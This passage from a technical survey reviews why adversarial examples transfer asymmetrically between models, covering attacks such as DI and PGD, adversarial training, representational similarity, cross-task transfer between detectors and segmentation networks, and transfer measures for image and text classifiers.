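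The main attack, DI, randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. With a randomly chosen source, it scored −0.16 on average, which is worse than the query attack. With the best source for each image, it scored 0.52. Three sources together scored 0.43 when chosen at random and 0.72 when chosen optimally. The targets were equally robust in every case, so their apparent resistance to a randomly chosen source came from poor attack directions. Mamede and colleagues' deepfake detectors also looked far more vulnerable when the attacker could use many sources.

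Ordinary PGD reached only 0.29 even with the best source. DI did better than traditional white-box attacks on images that needed larger changes to fool the target, but the traditional attacks often needed less distortion when a small change was enough.

An attacker can choose a better source without querying the target by testing each candidate's examples on the other available models. Choosing the source this way raised DI's score to 0.38. Choosing the source whose outputs on ordinary images were most similar to the target's gave only 0.18. Maho and colleagues point out that this similarity is symmetric but transfer is not, so similarity can't fully predict transfer.

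Low transfer shows that an attacker limited to that source, attack and budget would usually fail. It is evidence that the target is robust only if direct attacks on the target also need large changes. High transfer can also mislead when the attack finds the smallest change that fools its source. Fooling a robust source takes a large change, which may fool a weaker target even if the direction of the change is poorly chosen.

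### An experiment on the effect of extra steps

Published comparisons of weak and strong attacks often change the length of the perturbation along with the number of steps, and most report only the final success rate. A better test would track the source and target models throughout the attack. One could train several copies each of a model with a rough loss and a model with a smooth loss, then run PGD on each copy for 1,000 steps, using images that all of them classify correctly. At every step, one would record both models' margins, the cosine between their gradients, and the L2 length of the perturbation. Rescaling perturbations from different steps to the same length and testing them again would separate out the effect of length.

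If later steps overfit to the source, the target's margin should fall at first and then rise while the source's loss keeps climbing. If stronger optimisation doesn't hurt transfer, the target's margin should keep falling or level off. Repeating the attack with averaged gradients would test whether roughness causes the overfitting. If it does, the rise in the target's margin should shrink or come later. Running both versions of the attack in each direction would show whether extra steps reduce transfer from the rough model more than from the smooth one, which would explain some of the asymmetry.

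## How adversarial training changes transfer in each direction

Adversarial training, the main defence against adversarial examples, trains a model on images that PGD has altered to make it misclassify them. The result is called a robust model, although it resists only changes of roughly the size used in training. Adversarial training changes both the roughness of a model's loss and the patterns the model relies on, so it is relevant to several explanations of transfer. Each model in a pair can be robust or ordinary, which gives four cases of transfer.

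### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over the weights: the average, over training images, of the highest loss that any change δ within the budget can cause

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, it attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images under their true labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

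On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a ResNet and a version ten times as wide, using seven-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This training lowered the wide network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under seven-step PGD from 4.1% to 50.0%. When trained on one-step FGSM examples instead, the wide network had at least 95.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD.

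### Four cases on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues then made PGD examples on each network and tested them on separately initialised networks, with the same budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for the wide networks. The last column gives a form of relative transfer, which is the accuracy lost to the transferred attack divided by the accuracy lost to a direct attack.

| Source and target | Clean accuracy | After transferred attack | After direct attack | Relative transfer |
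|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 1.05 |
| Ordinary to robust | 87.3% | 86.0% | 50.0% | 0.03 |
| Robust to ordinary | 95.2% | 79.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |
| Robust to robust | 87.3% | 64.2% | 50.0% | 0.62 |

PGD training protected the target almost completely from examples made on an ordinary source, which lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 points. It gave no such protection against examples made on another robust source, which lowered the robust target's accuracy by 23.1 points and the ordinary target's by 15.5. The narrower networks showed the same pattern, with relative transfer of 0.94, 0.04, 0.23 and 0.67 in the order of the table.

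A pair with one robust member is therefore strongly asymmetric. The robust network is both the better source and the harder target.

The paper also concluded that greater capacity reduces transfer, but its comparison of wide and narrow robust networks gives little support for this. Wide networks kept 64.2% accuracy against adversarial examples made on each other, and narrow ones kept 57.7%. However, the wide networks had higher clean accuracy, and measured from that starting point, the wide target lost 23.1 points and the narrow one 21.7.

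### Slightly robust sources

The robust sources of 2017 were poor at attacking ordinary targets, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that much milder adversarial training makes sources better at attacking them. Their sources were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet to resist L2 changes of length ε, starting from ε = 0 (ordinary training). They made targeted examples from 1,000 images, each assigned a random wrong class. The attack ran for 300 steps with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and used momentum, random image transformations and gradient blurring.

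The table gives the share of examples that the target model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

| Target | Ordinary source | Source with ε = 0.1 | Source with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
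| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An ε of 0.1 was close to the best value for every convolutional target, even though the attack's own budget allows a change about 240 times as long. Attacks on the transformers worked best from somewhat more robust sources. The best value also depends on the attack. The figures above come from an attack that directly raises the chosen class's score. With the cross-entropy loss, success on VGG-16 rose from 9.6% to 59.4% and then to 69.3% as the source became more robust.

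Against robust targets (ε = 3), examples from an ordinary source hardly worked, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust, with no early peak. The best source therefore depends on the target's training as well as its architecture.

Springer and colleagues explain both trends by the patterns the models use. A slightly robust network still uses many of the patterns that ordinary networks use, but relies less on the few that are easiest to reverse, which another model may lack. A very robust network ignores so many fragile patterns that attacks on it leave an ordinary target's patterns largely intact. The results of their test with matched representations, described earlier, fit this explanation. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between the attacked image's representation and the one it was meant to imitate was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a source trained at ε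 = 0.1 and 0.33 again at ε = 5.

### Smoothness gained, alignment lost

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall in terms of gradients. They split the adversarial training loss into two parts:

adversarial loss = loss on the clean image + largest rise in loss within the budget

If the clean image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the rise is approximately

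½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the loss's greatest curvature at that image. Training against a larger ε therefore puts a heavier penalty on curvature and produces a smoother loss. PGD examples made on a smoother source depend less on small bumps that other models don't have.

The researchers adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a range of perturbation budgets ε. As ε increased, smoothness improved steeply at first and then levelled off, while gradient alignment with other models fell gradually throughout. The gain in smoothness therefore outweighs the loss of alignment at small ε, but there is little smoothness left to gain at larger ε.

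They then compared sources trained in many different ways. For a fixed target and attack budget, smoothness and alignment together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in transfer success. Smoothness became more important relative to alignment as the budget grew. With a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation between alignment and transfer success fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and transfer success rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This makes sense because a gradient measured at the clean image has to remain useful over a longer distance when the budget is large.

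These results qualify the finding by Demontis and colleagues that smoother models are better sources. Heavy adversarial training gives a very smooth model that is a worse source than a moderately smooth one.

It is less clear why alignment falls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifts the training data away from natural images, and that a larger budget shifts it further. They tested this by shifting the data in other ways, such as mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup cut the alignment between a ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.035. Even a small amount of mixup lowered transfer at 8/255 from 71.4% to 49.1%. Shifting the data can therefore reduce alignment, but this doesn't establish that the shift causes the drop in adversarial training, which also discourages fragile patterns.

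### Do robust models grow alike?

If adversarial training led different networks to the same solution, that would easily explain the high transfer between robust models. Two MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues inspected, which differed only in their random initial weights, showed signs of this. Each used just 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, as simple brightness thresholds. The two networks also favoured and disfavoured the same classes.

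In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) looked for the same convergence between different architectures. Ordinary photographs are a poor test, because features that occur together can make two networks look more alike than they are. A network that recognises cats by their ears and one that recognises them by their tails will both respond to a photograph of a cat. To avoid this problem, Jones (2022) describes, in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, altering a picture of a toucan until one network's representation of it matches that of a cat. If that network uses only tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear-based network won't respond to it.

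Across nine ImageNet architectures, CKA similarity averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on the altered pictures. Similarity rose as the networks became more robust, and making one network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, including ordinary networks. Jones and colleagues also found that the overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric.

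Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, reached a compatible result on CIFAR-10 with ResNets and VGGs. They measured whether one network also ignores the input changes that another ignores. Robust networks scored highly with each other, even across architectures, but scores dropped when only one network was robust.

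*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found limits to this convergence when it repeated the work with four similarity measures and three datasets. On altered pictures, robust networks were more alike on all three datasets. On ordinary photographs, this held for the full ImageNet but not consistently for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less as robustness rose, which the paper traced to the final classification layer. Retraining that layer made the predictions more alike.

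An untargeted attack can transfer despite this kind of disagreement. If the attack moves both models' representations in the same way, both models can err even though their last layers assign the image to different wrong classes. The disagreement should matter more for targeted attacks.

### Robust sources on ImageNet in 2025

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, in *Defense That Attacks*, ran the largest test of the four cases. They paired 36 ordinarily trained ImageNet architectures with robust versions trained with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. To save time, they used "free" adversarial training, which computes the image and weight gradients in the same pass through the network and repeats each batch four times.

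The transfer test used four small architectures as sources (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack was momentum integrated gradients (MIG) with a budget of 16/255. Like PGD, MIG takes repeated signed steps within the budget, but it averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, weights the result by pixel value, and adds momentum. The researchers chose it because it transferred better than PGD between convolutional networks and transformers.

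The table averages accuracy over 32 pairs in each case, on 2,000 images.

| Source and target | Clean accuracy | After transferred attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust to ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarial examples from robust source models reduced accuracy more on both kinds of target. When both models were convolutional and robust, target accuracy fell to 9.02%. Transfer between robust models of different kinds was weaker. Target accuracy was 19.3% when convolutional networks attacked the transformer and 23.8% in the other direction. For robust transformers attacking each other, the text reports 11.95%, but the full results contain only one such pair, at 6.90%.

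The paper emphasises that robust targets were less accurate than ordinary ones under attack from robust sources. Much of that difference existed before the attack, which lowered accuracy by 51.7 points for the ordinary targets and 51.2 for the robust ones. The robust targets did lose a larger share of the accuracy they could lose, but the difference was smaller than the accuracies under attack suggest.

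Awad and colleagues attribute the results to the models using different parts of an image. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. A few such pictures illustrate the explanation but can't show that it accounts for the transfer rates.

### Why the 2017 and 2025 results seem to conflict

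Mądry and colleagues concluded that adversarial training reduces transfer, while Awad and colleagues concluded that it increases transfer. Their experiments differ in several ways, and the two groups drew their conclusions from different comparisons.

| | CIFAR-10, 2017 | ImageNet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 8/255 | 2/255 |
| Attack budget | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Models in a pair | Same design, or a wider copy | Small source, larger target, usually of another family |
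| Ordinary target, ordinary source | 0.0% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary target, robust source | 79.7% | 26.6% |
| Robust target, ordinary source | 86.0% | 48.1% |
| Robust target, robust source | 64.2% | 13.2% |

The 2017 conclusion rests on comparing a robust pair of models with an ordinary pair, so both the source and the target differ. When the target is robust and only the source differs, adversarial examples from a robust source do far more harm in both studies than those from an ordinary source.

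Robust targets fared so much worse in 2025 because of the difference in attack budgets. The 2017 attack stayed within the limit that the networks had been trained to resist, and even a direct attack left them 50% accurate. The 2025 attack used eight times the training budget. Direct PGD at just 5/255 cut the accuracy of those eight robust targets to between 6% and 13%.

The studies disagree only about ordinary targets. Against these, an ordinary source did far better than a robust one in 2017 and slightly worse in 2025. This is probably partly because the adversarially trained sources in 2025 were only mildly robust, which is the range where Springer and Zhang found an advantage. A robust source also had no room to improve on the 2017 baseline, because adversarial examples already transferred perfectly between two ordinary networks of the same design.

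Three pairs from 2025 support this. In each, a small source attacked a larger, ordinary version of the same design, and the ordinary source was the better one:

| Pair (ordinary target) | Accuracy left by ordinary source | Accuracy left by robust source |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4% | 22.9% |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.9% | 39.5% |

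The ordinary source's advantage did not extend to less closely related models. When adversarial examples made on MobileNetV2 were tested on an ordinarily trained MobileNetV3-Large, the target's accuracy was 21.3% if the source was ordinarily trained and 11.1% if it was adversarially trained.

One mechanism can produce both results. Suppose images contain a sturdy pattern of strength 1 and two fragile patterns of strength 0.2 each. Ordinary model A's margin is the strength of the sturdy pattern plus three times that of the first fragile pattern. Ordinary model B's margin is the strength of the sturdy pattern plus three times that of the second. Robust model R uses only the sturdy pattern. The attacker changes the three strengths within an L2 budget.

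| Attack made on | Tried on | Clean margin | Fall at budget 0.6 | Fall at budget 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A copy of A | 1.6 | 1.90 (fooled) | 5.69 (fooled) |
| A | B | 1.6 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| A | R | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| R | A or B | 1.6 | 0.60 | 1.80 (fooled) |
| R | A copy of R | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.80 (fooled) |

At the small budget, the attack transfers only between copies of the ordinary model, much as in 2017. At the large budget, examples made on the robust model transfer to every model, while those made on the ordinary model still transfer only to its copy.

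### Gradients or shared patterns

Both views explain the main asymmetry. On the gradient view, a robust target is hard to fool because its loss rises slowly, and a robust source is effective because its smooth loss gives PGD a direction that also works on other models. On the shared-pattern view, an attack on an ordinary model mostly reverses fragile patterns that a robust model does not use, while an attack on a robust model has to alter sturdier patterns that ordinary models also use. The two views give identical numbers in the illustration because the patterns a linear model uses are its gradient.

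The size of the target's gradient can't by itself explain why adversarial examples transfer so well between robust models. If only size mattered, a robust target would resist every source about equally. The source and target gradients must also be better aligned when both models are robust, and the measurements by Zhang and colleagues show this. The cosine similarity with a robust VGG-16 was 0.178 for a lightly robust ResNet-18, compared with 0.131 for an ordinary ResNet-18. The formula doesn't explain why alignment increases, but shared robust features would.

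The predictions differ when a source is smooth but has had no adversarial training. If smoothness is what makes a good source, examples from such a model should transfer well to robust targets too. Zhang and colleagues trained one by combining sharpness-aware minimisation with a penalty on large input gradients. The table shows untargeted transfer from ResNet-18s to two robust VGG-16s, one adversarially trained against L2 changes of 0.01 and the other against changes of 0.05.

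| Source | Target trained at 0.01 | Target trained at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.3% | 22.5% |
| Smooth, no adversarial training | 89.2% | 47.1% |
| Adversarially trained like the target | 77.0% | 69.6% |

Smoothness improved transfer to both targets, and on the less robust target the smooth source did better than the matching source. On the more robust target, the matching source did better by 22 points, as one would expect if it and the target relied on the same patterns. These results don't fully separate the effect of smoothness from that of shared patterns, because penalising input gradients also makes a model somewhat robust and may change the patterns it uses.

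Matching the target's training doesn't always help. A source trained with mixup had much better alignment with a mixup-trained target than an ordinary source did (0.160 against 0.038), yet its examples fooled that target less often (54.4% against 69.3%). The gradient view can explain this result if it includes smoothness as well as alignment, because mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 models' losses rougher. The pattern view would predict the opposite result if it were based only on how much two models have in common.

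The gradient and pattern views also differ on relative transfer under L2. The gradient view predicts that, to first order, it is equal in both directions, even between an ordinary and a robust model. Under the pattern view, it can be higher from the robust model, because any successful attack on that model weakens patterns that both models use, while PGD can use its whole budget on an ordinary model's fragile patterns and leave the robust model unaffected. The 2017 figures of 0.17 and 0.03 lean towards the pattern view, but they measure accuracy rather than margins and come from L-infinity attacks, for which the gradient view also permits asymmetry. Repeating the experiment with L2 attacks and recording the margins would be a fairer test.

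## Why transfer between models of different tasks is asymmetric

An attack made on one model can harm another that performs a different task. For example, one network might draw boxes around cars while the other matches photographs to captions. By contrast, a robust model and an ordinary one perform the same task, as do deepfake detectors trained on different kinds of fakes. Attacks between models with different tasks often do much more harm in one direction than in the other. Measuring that difference requires a way to compare harm to two outputs that have little in common.

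### Comparing harm to different outputs

Researchers usually measure harm as the fall in the target's score on its own task. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object, and an instance segmentation network marks each object's pixels. The usual score for both is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many objects the network finds and how many of its predictions are correct. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class without separating the objects, and its score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A common score for matching photographs to captions is the share of photographs for which the network ranks the right caption first.

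A ten-point drop means something different on each task's scoring scale. Models start from different scores, so some can fall further than others. The score expected from chance also differs. If an attack made the answers random, a classifier with two equally common classes would still be right half the time, and one with ten equally common classes would be right a tenth of the time.

Which of two models is the better source of transferable examples can depend on how transfer is measured. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD examples on six detectors and five instance segmentation networks for driving scenes, then tested every network on every set of examples. Examples made on a Faster R-CNN detector lowered the score of a Mask R-CNN segmentation network from 19.8 to 1.5. Examples made on the segmentation network lowered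 the detector's score from 30.2 to 8.8. The segmentation network is the better source by points lost (21.4 against 18.3), but it had only 19.8 points to lose as a target. The detector is the better source by relative transfer (0.92 against 0.71), which divides the harm by that of a direct attack on the same target.

In all 30 pairs of one detector and one segmentation network, relative transfer is higher from the detector to the segmentation network than in the other direction. When transfer is measured in points lost, the direction reverses for 18 of those pairs. Rescoring the same attacks isolates the effect of the success measure on the asymmetry without a new experiment.

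Relative transfer doesn't remove every difference between scales. As a network's internal features deteriorate, its masks may fall below the required overlap sooner than its boxes do. The mask score would then drop faster than the box score even if the damage to the features were the same.

### The direction of strongest response

Liang and colleagues avoid task scores and measure how far an attack moves a model's outputs. Write J_A for model A's Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each of its outputs changes with each input. For a small change δ,

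change in A's outputs ≈ J_A δ

The best attack on A within an L2 budget is the input change δ_A that maximizes the length of J_A δ. It lies along the top right singular vector of the Jacobian J_A, the input direction to which A's outputs respond most. The loss can weight some outputs more than others, but the formulas are simplest when it measures only the length of the output change.

Their measure α₁, the form of relative transfer defined earlier, then becomes the average over the data of

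‖J_B δ_A‖ / ‖J_B δ_B‖

This records how far the attack moves B's outputs but not which way. A second measure, α₂, records whether the two models' outputs move in a consistent relation to each other. For each input x, let a(x) be the direction in which the attack on A moves A's outputs, and b(x) the direction in which it moves B's, both scaled to length 1. Then

α₂(A→B) = ‖ average over x of a(x) b(x)ᵀ ‖

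where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Like α₁, α₂ lies between 0 and 1.

Liang and colleagues show why α₁ is not enough with two functions of a single number, x² and sgn(x) · x², where sgn(x) is the sign of x. Both outputs change most when x moves away from zero, so every attack transfers perfectly and α₁ is 1 in both directions. The attack raises both outputs when x is positive, but raises the first and lowers the second when x is negative. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, these cases cancel and α₂ is 0. On that range, multiplying one function by a constant and adding another constant can't turn it into the other. If x instead lies between 0 and 2, the functions are identical and α₂ is 1.

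The main theorem connects transfer with how well one can rebuild A's outputs from B's. Let W be a matrix, the same for all inputs, that converts changes in B's outputs into estimates of the changes in A's. Then

smallest possible ‖J_A − W J_B‖ = √(1 − q) · ‖J_A‖

The norms here average over the data, and q lies between 0 and 1. It is large when attacks on A move B's outputs far and consistently. It accounts for both the best attack on A and weaker ones, which use the direction A responds to most among those perpendicular to the best attack, then the next, and so on. If q is 1, every change in A's outputs can be worked out from the change in B's.

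Further theorems extend this from changes in the outputs to the outputs themselves, assuming that the rebuilding error varies smoothly and allowing for a small shift in the data. To choose a pretrained model to adapt to a new task, one can train a rough model on that task, attack it, and try the resulting adversarial examples on each pretrained candidate. High transfer suggests that a linear layer added to the candidate could do the new task well. The theory guarantees less about attacks made on the candidate and tried on the new model, because the result depends on which model has more outputs.

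Liang and colleagues call adversarial transfer "symmetric" to mean that the same definitions work from A to B and from B to A. Adapting a pretrained model, by contrast, has only one direction, towards the true labels of the new task. Adversarial transfer can still have different values in the two directions, as it does in their measurements on text classifiers.

### An illustration with two directions

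Suppose model A has one output, which responds only to an input direction u, with strength 1. Model B has two outputs. One responds to u with strength 2, and the other responds to a perpendicular direction v with strength 3. The attacker has an L2 budget of 1.

The best attack on A lies entirely along u. It moves B's outputs by 2, compared with 3 for a direct attack on B, so relative transfer from A to B is 0.67. The best attack on B lies entirely along v, which has no effect on A's outputs, so relative transfer from B to A is 0.

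The earlier first-order formula made relative transfer equal in both directions under L2, but it assumed that the attacker raises a single number, the loss. A model with several outputs can have several directions of response, and an attack that maximises the total movement picks the strongest. The asymmetry disappears or reverses if the models or the budget change:

| Case | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|
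| Original models, L2 budget | 0.67 | 0 |
| B responds to u with strength 4 instead of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B has one output, which adds its two responses | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A has a second output, which responds to v with strength 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Original models, L-infinity budget, u and v are separate pixels | 0.55 | 1 |

In the fourth row, the direction reverses because A now responds to v almost as strongly as to u. As long as A responds most to u and B to v, B is the better source whenever A's response to v divided by its response to u is greater than B's response to u divided by its response to v. Here that means a strength above 0.67.

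The asymmetry reverses in the last row because the attack on B moves every pixel that A uses by the full budget, as in the earlier L-infinity illustration. A model that uses a broader range of features can therefore be the worse source under L2 but the better one under L-infinity.

The theorem also gives different results in the two directions. With the original models, A's output is always half of B's first output, so q is 1. In the other direction, A's output contains no information about B's response to v. That response accounts for 9/13 of B's total squared response, so q is 4/13. The best attack on B has no effect on A, but q is still above 0 because it also counts B's weaker response to u.

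### Image and text classifiers

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues trained five image classifiers with different architectures on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on STL-10. They used PGD to make adversarial examples on the STL-10 model and tried them on the other five. α₁ ranged from 0.32 for LeNet to 0.61 for ResNet-50. Networks with higher α₁ were generally easier to adapt to STL-10. Across individual images, the correlation between α₁ and the adapted model's loss was −0.51, so α₁ accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss.

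The opposite kind of test used five ResNet-18s, each trained on a different mixture of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, to attack an STL-10 model trained only on vehicles. As the mixture became more like the target's training data, α₁ rose from 0.31 to 0.36. The correlation across individual images was only −0.06.

These experiments used different sets of models, and each measured transfer in only one direction, so they can't show whether transfer was asymmetric. The first experiment also changed the task only slightly, because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes.

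The text experiments did measure transfer in both directions between the same pairs of models. The researchers trained versions of BERT, a language model, on five datasets. IMDB, MR and Yelp contain reviews to label as positive or negative, AG contains news stories to sort by topic, and Fake contains articles to label as genuine or fake. Instead of PGD, they used T3, an attack designed for text. The table gives α₁ between the IMDB model and each of the others, measured with 1,000 adversarial texts in each direction.

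| Other model | From the IMDB model | To the IMDB model |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.743 | 0.584 |
| Yelp | 0.562 | 0.648 |
| AG | 0.295 | 0.293 |
| Fake | 0.028 | 0.150 |

The AG and Fake models had different tasks from the IMDB model. Transfer between the IMDB and AG models was nearly equal in both directions, but transfer from the Fake model to the IMDB model was about five times as high as the reverse. The models that shared the IMDB model's task also showed gaps, in opposite directions, so asymmetry does not require different tasks. All the texts came from the IMDB test data, which was outside the AG and Fake models' training material. The correlation between α₁ and how well a model adapted was also weak here, at 0.27 in each direction.

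### Detectors and segmentation networks

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured transfer in both directions between two detectors and two semantic segmentation networks. Their attack gives every pixel or candidate box a random wrong label. It then repeatedly follows the gradients of the pixels or boxes that the network still labels correctly, stopping when none remain or after 150 to 200 steps. Unlike PGD, it does not project the change back into a fixed budget.

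The table gives relative transfer, calculated from the published scores on 687 photographs. The models were built on the convolutional networks VGG, ZFNet and AlexNet.

| Detector | Segmentation network | Detector to segmentation | Segmentation to detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| ZFNet | AlexNet | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| ZFNet | VGG | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| VGG | AlexNet | 0.04 | 0.004 |

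By relative transfer, the detector is the better source in every pair, although the two VGG models are nearly equal. By points lost, the VGG segmentation network is the slightly better source, since its examples lowered the detector's score by 12.6 points and the detector's examples lowered its score by 11.8. Attack size doesn't seem to explain the detector's lead in relative transfer. On the models' main test sets, the typical perturbation computed on the VGG detector was about half as large as the one computed on the VGG segmentation network, so an equal budget would probably widen that lead.

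Sharing a network architecture mattered more for transfer than sharing a task. The VGG detector lost 12.6 points to adversarial examples from the VGG segmentation network but only 2.3 to those from the ZFNet detector.

Chen and colleagues' comparison is better because they used PGD with the same budget, 16/255, for every model. They ran 40 steps on each of 1,000 images of driving scenes from BDD100K. Averaged over their 30 pairs, relative transfer was 0.76 from detectors to segmentation networks and 0.52 in the other direction.

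Eight of the networks have a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone, with two detectors and two segmentation networks at each depth. These let us compare transfer only between sources and targets with the same backbone. The table again gives relative transfer.

| Source and target | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector to the other detector | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Detector to segmentation network | 0.95 | 0.92 |
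| Segmentation network to detector | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Segmentation network to the other segmentation network | 0.97 | 0.98 |

When the target is a detector, examples from the other detector do much more harm than examples from a segmentation network. Both comparisons use the same targets and the same success measure, so the measure can't explain this gap. When the target is a segmentation network, examples from detectors and from segmentation networks work almost equally well.

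One possible explanation is that detectors use nearly all the fragile patterns that segmentation networks use, plus others. This would make detectors the better source of transferable adversarial examples under an L-infinity constraint.

The design of the networks could also explain the asymmetry. The segmentation networks in this table first find a box for each object and then draw a mask inside it. An attack that ruins the boxes therefore ruins the masks too, while an attack on a segmentation network may use part of its perturbation budget on the masks alone. The amount of training could also matter, since BDD100K has about ten times as many images with boxes as with masks. Chen and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so their results don't isolate the effect of breadth.

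A single change can harm both models even when transfer between them is low. Chen and colleagues attacked a Mask R-CNN segmentation network and tried the examples on RetinaNet, a detector with a different backbone. RetinaNet's score fell only from 29.8 to 18.2. When they attacked both networks at once, RetinaNet's score fell to 0.12 and Mask R-CNN's to 0.37. An attack on one network has no term in its loss that favours changes that also harm the other.

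Two models can make different mistakes even when transfer between them is high. Examples made on a Faster R-CNN caused its score and that of a Mask R-CNN with the same backbone to collapse, but they produced many more false objects on the Faster R-CNN. Chen and colleagues use such disagreements to detect attacks. A fall in score, like α₁, measures how much the output has deteriorated, but not whether the two models' outputs changed in a related way.

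### Shared pretraining

Models for different tasks often start from the same pretrained network, so they share features. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes attacking such a network without using any information about the final task. When classification and segmentation models shared the network, these attacks harmed them nearly as much as attacks designed for each task. The attacks transferred inconsistently between different pretrained networks.

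But a common starting point doesn't guarantee high transfer. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used PGD to attack CLIP, which matches images with captions, and DenseCLIP, a detector fine-tuned from CLIP. Both had ResNet-50 backbones, and the L-infinity budget was 8/255. Examples made on CLIP lowered DenseCLIP's score by about 15% of its clean value, while examples made on DenseCLIP lowered CLIP's score by 9%. Direct attacks reduced both scores almost to zero, so these figures are close to relative transfer.

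According to the paper's summary, examples from detection and segmentation often transfer better than examples from coarser tasks such as caption matching, but the plain PGD results for CLIP and DenseCLIP show the opposite.

CLIP resisted DenseCLIP's examples because of the direction of the attack, not because CLIP itself was robust. Liu and colleagues attacked DenseCLIP with a budget of 6/255 and then CLIP with 2/255. Together, the two attacks lowered the detection score by 79% and the caption score by 99.5%. When they attacked CLIP first with the same division of the budget, the caption score fell by only 14.5%. The later attack on DenseCLIP had largely undone the earlier one, which fits their observation that the two models' gradients often conflict.

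Shared pretraining also cannot by itself favour one direction, because both models start from the same weights. It can affect asymmetry indirectly if one task changes the original features more than the other. For example, CLIP kept its original weights, while DenseCLIP changed them. Testing this would require comparing model pairs with the same architectures and tasks, some sharing pretrained weights and some not, which none of these studies does. In the tests by Xie and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, models with different backbones differed in both architecture and pretrained weights.

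Asymmetry can occur even when two tasks share most of one network. *UniNet* (Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz, 2021) trained a single network on street scenes to do semantic tasks, such as labelling objects, and geometric tasks, such as estimating depth. Under attack, the semantic tasks interacted strongly with one another, as did the geometric tasks, but the relationship between the two groups was asymmetric. Separate pretraining cannot be the reason, since there was only one network. The result is weaker evidence about separately trained models, which may not share any features.

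### Hard tasks and small margins

A model for a hard task often has small margins, so an attack can change its prediction even if it loses most of its effect in transfer.

This can reverse the direction of the asymmetry given by relative transfer. In the original illustration under L2, if A has a second output that responds to v with strength 0.5, relative transfer is 0.67 from A to B and 0.50 from B to A. Suppose A does a hard task and errs once its outputs move by 0.4, while B does an easy task and errs only once its outputs move by 2.5.

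| Attack made on | Tried on | Movement | Movement needed | Fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| B | B | 3.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| A | B | 2.0 | 2.5 | No |
| B | A | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |

By relative transfer A is the better source, but only the attack on B fools the other model.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, compared transfer on three tasks of different difficulty: distinguishing bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained classifiers using three architectures and photographs from two search engines. F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) were 0.96 to 0.99 on the bicycle task, which was the easiest, and 0.82 to 0.95 on the task with men and women. Seven attacks, including PGD, transferred poorly on the bicycle task and well on the task with men and women.

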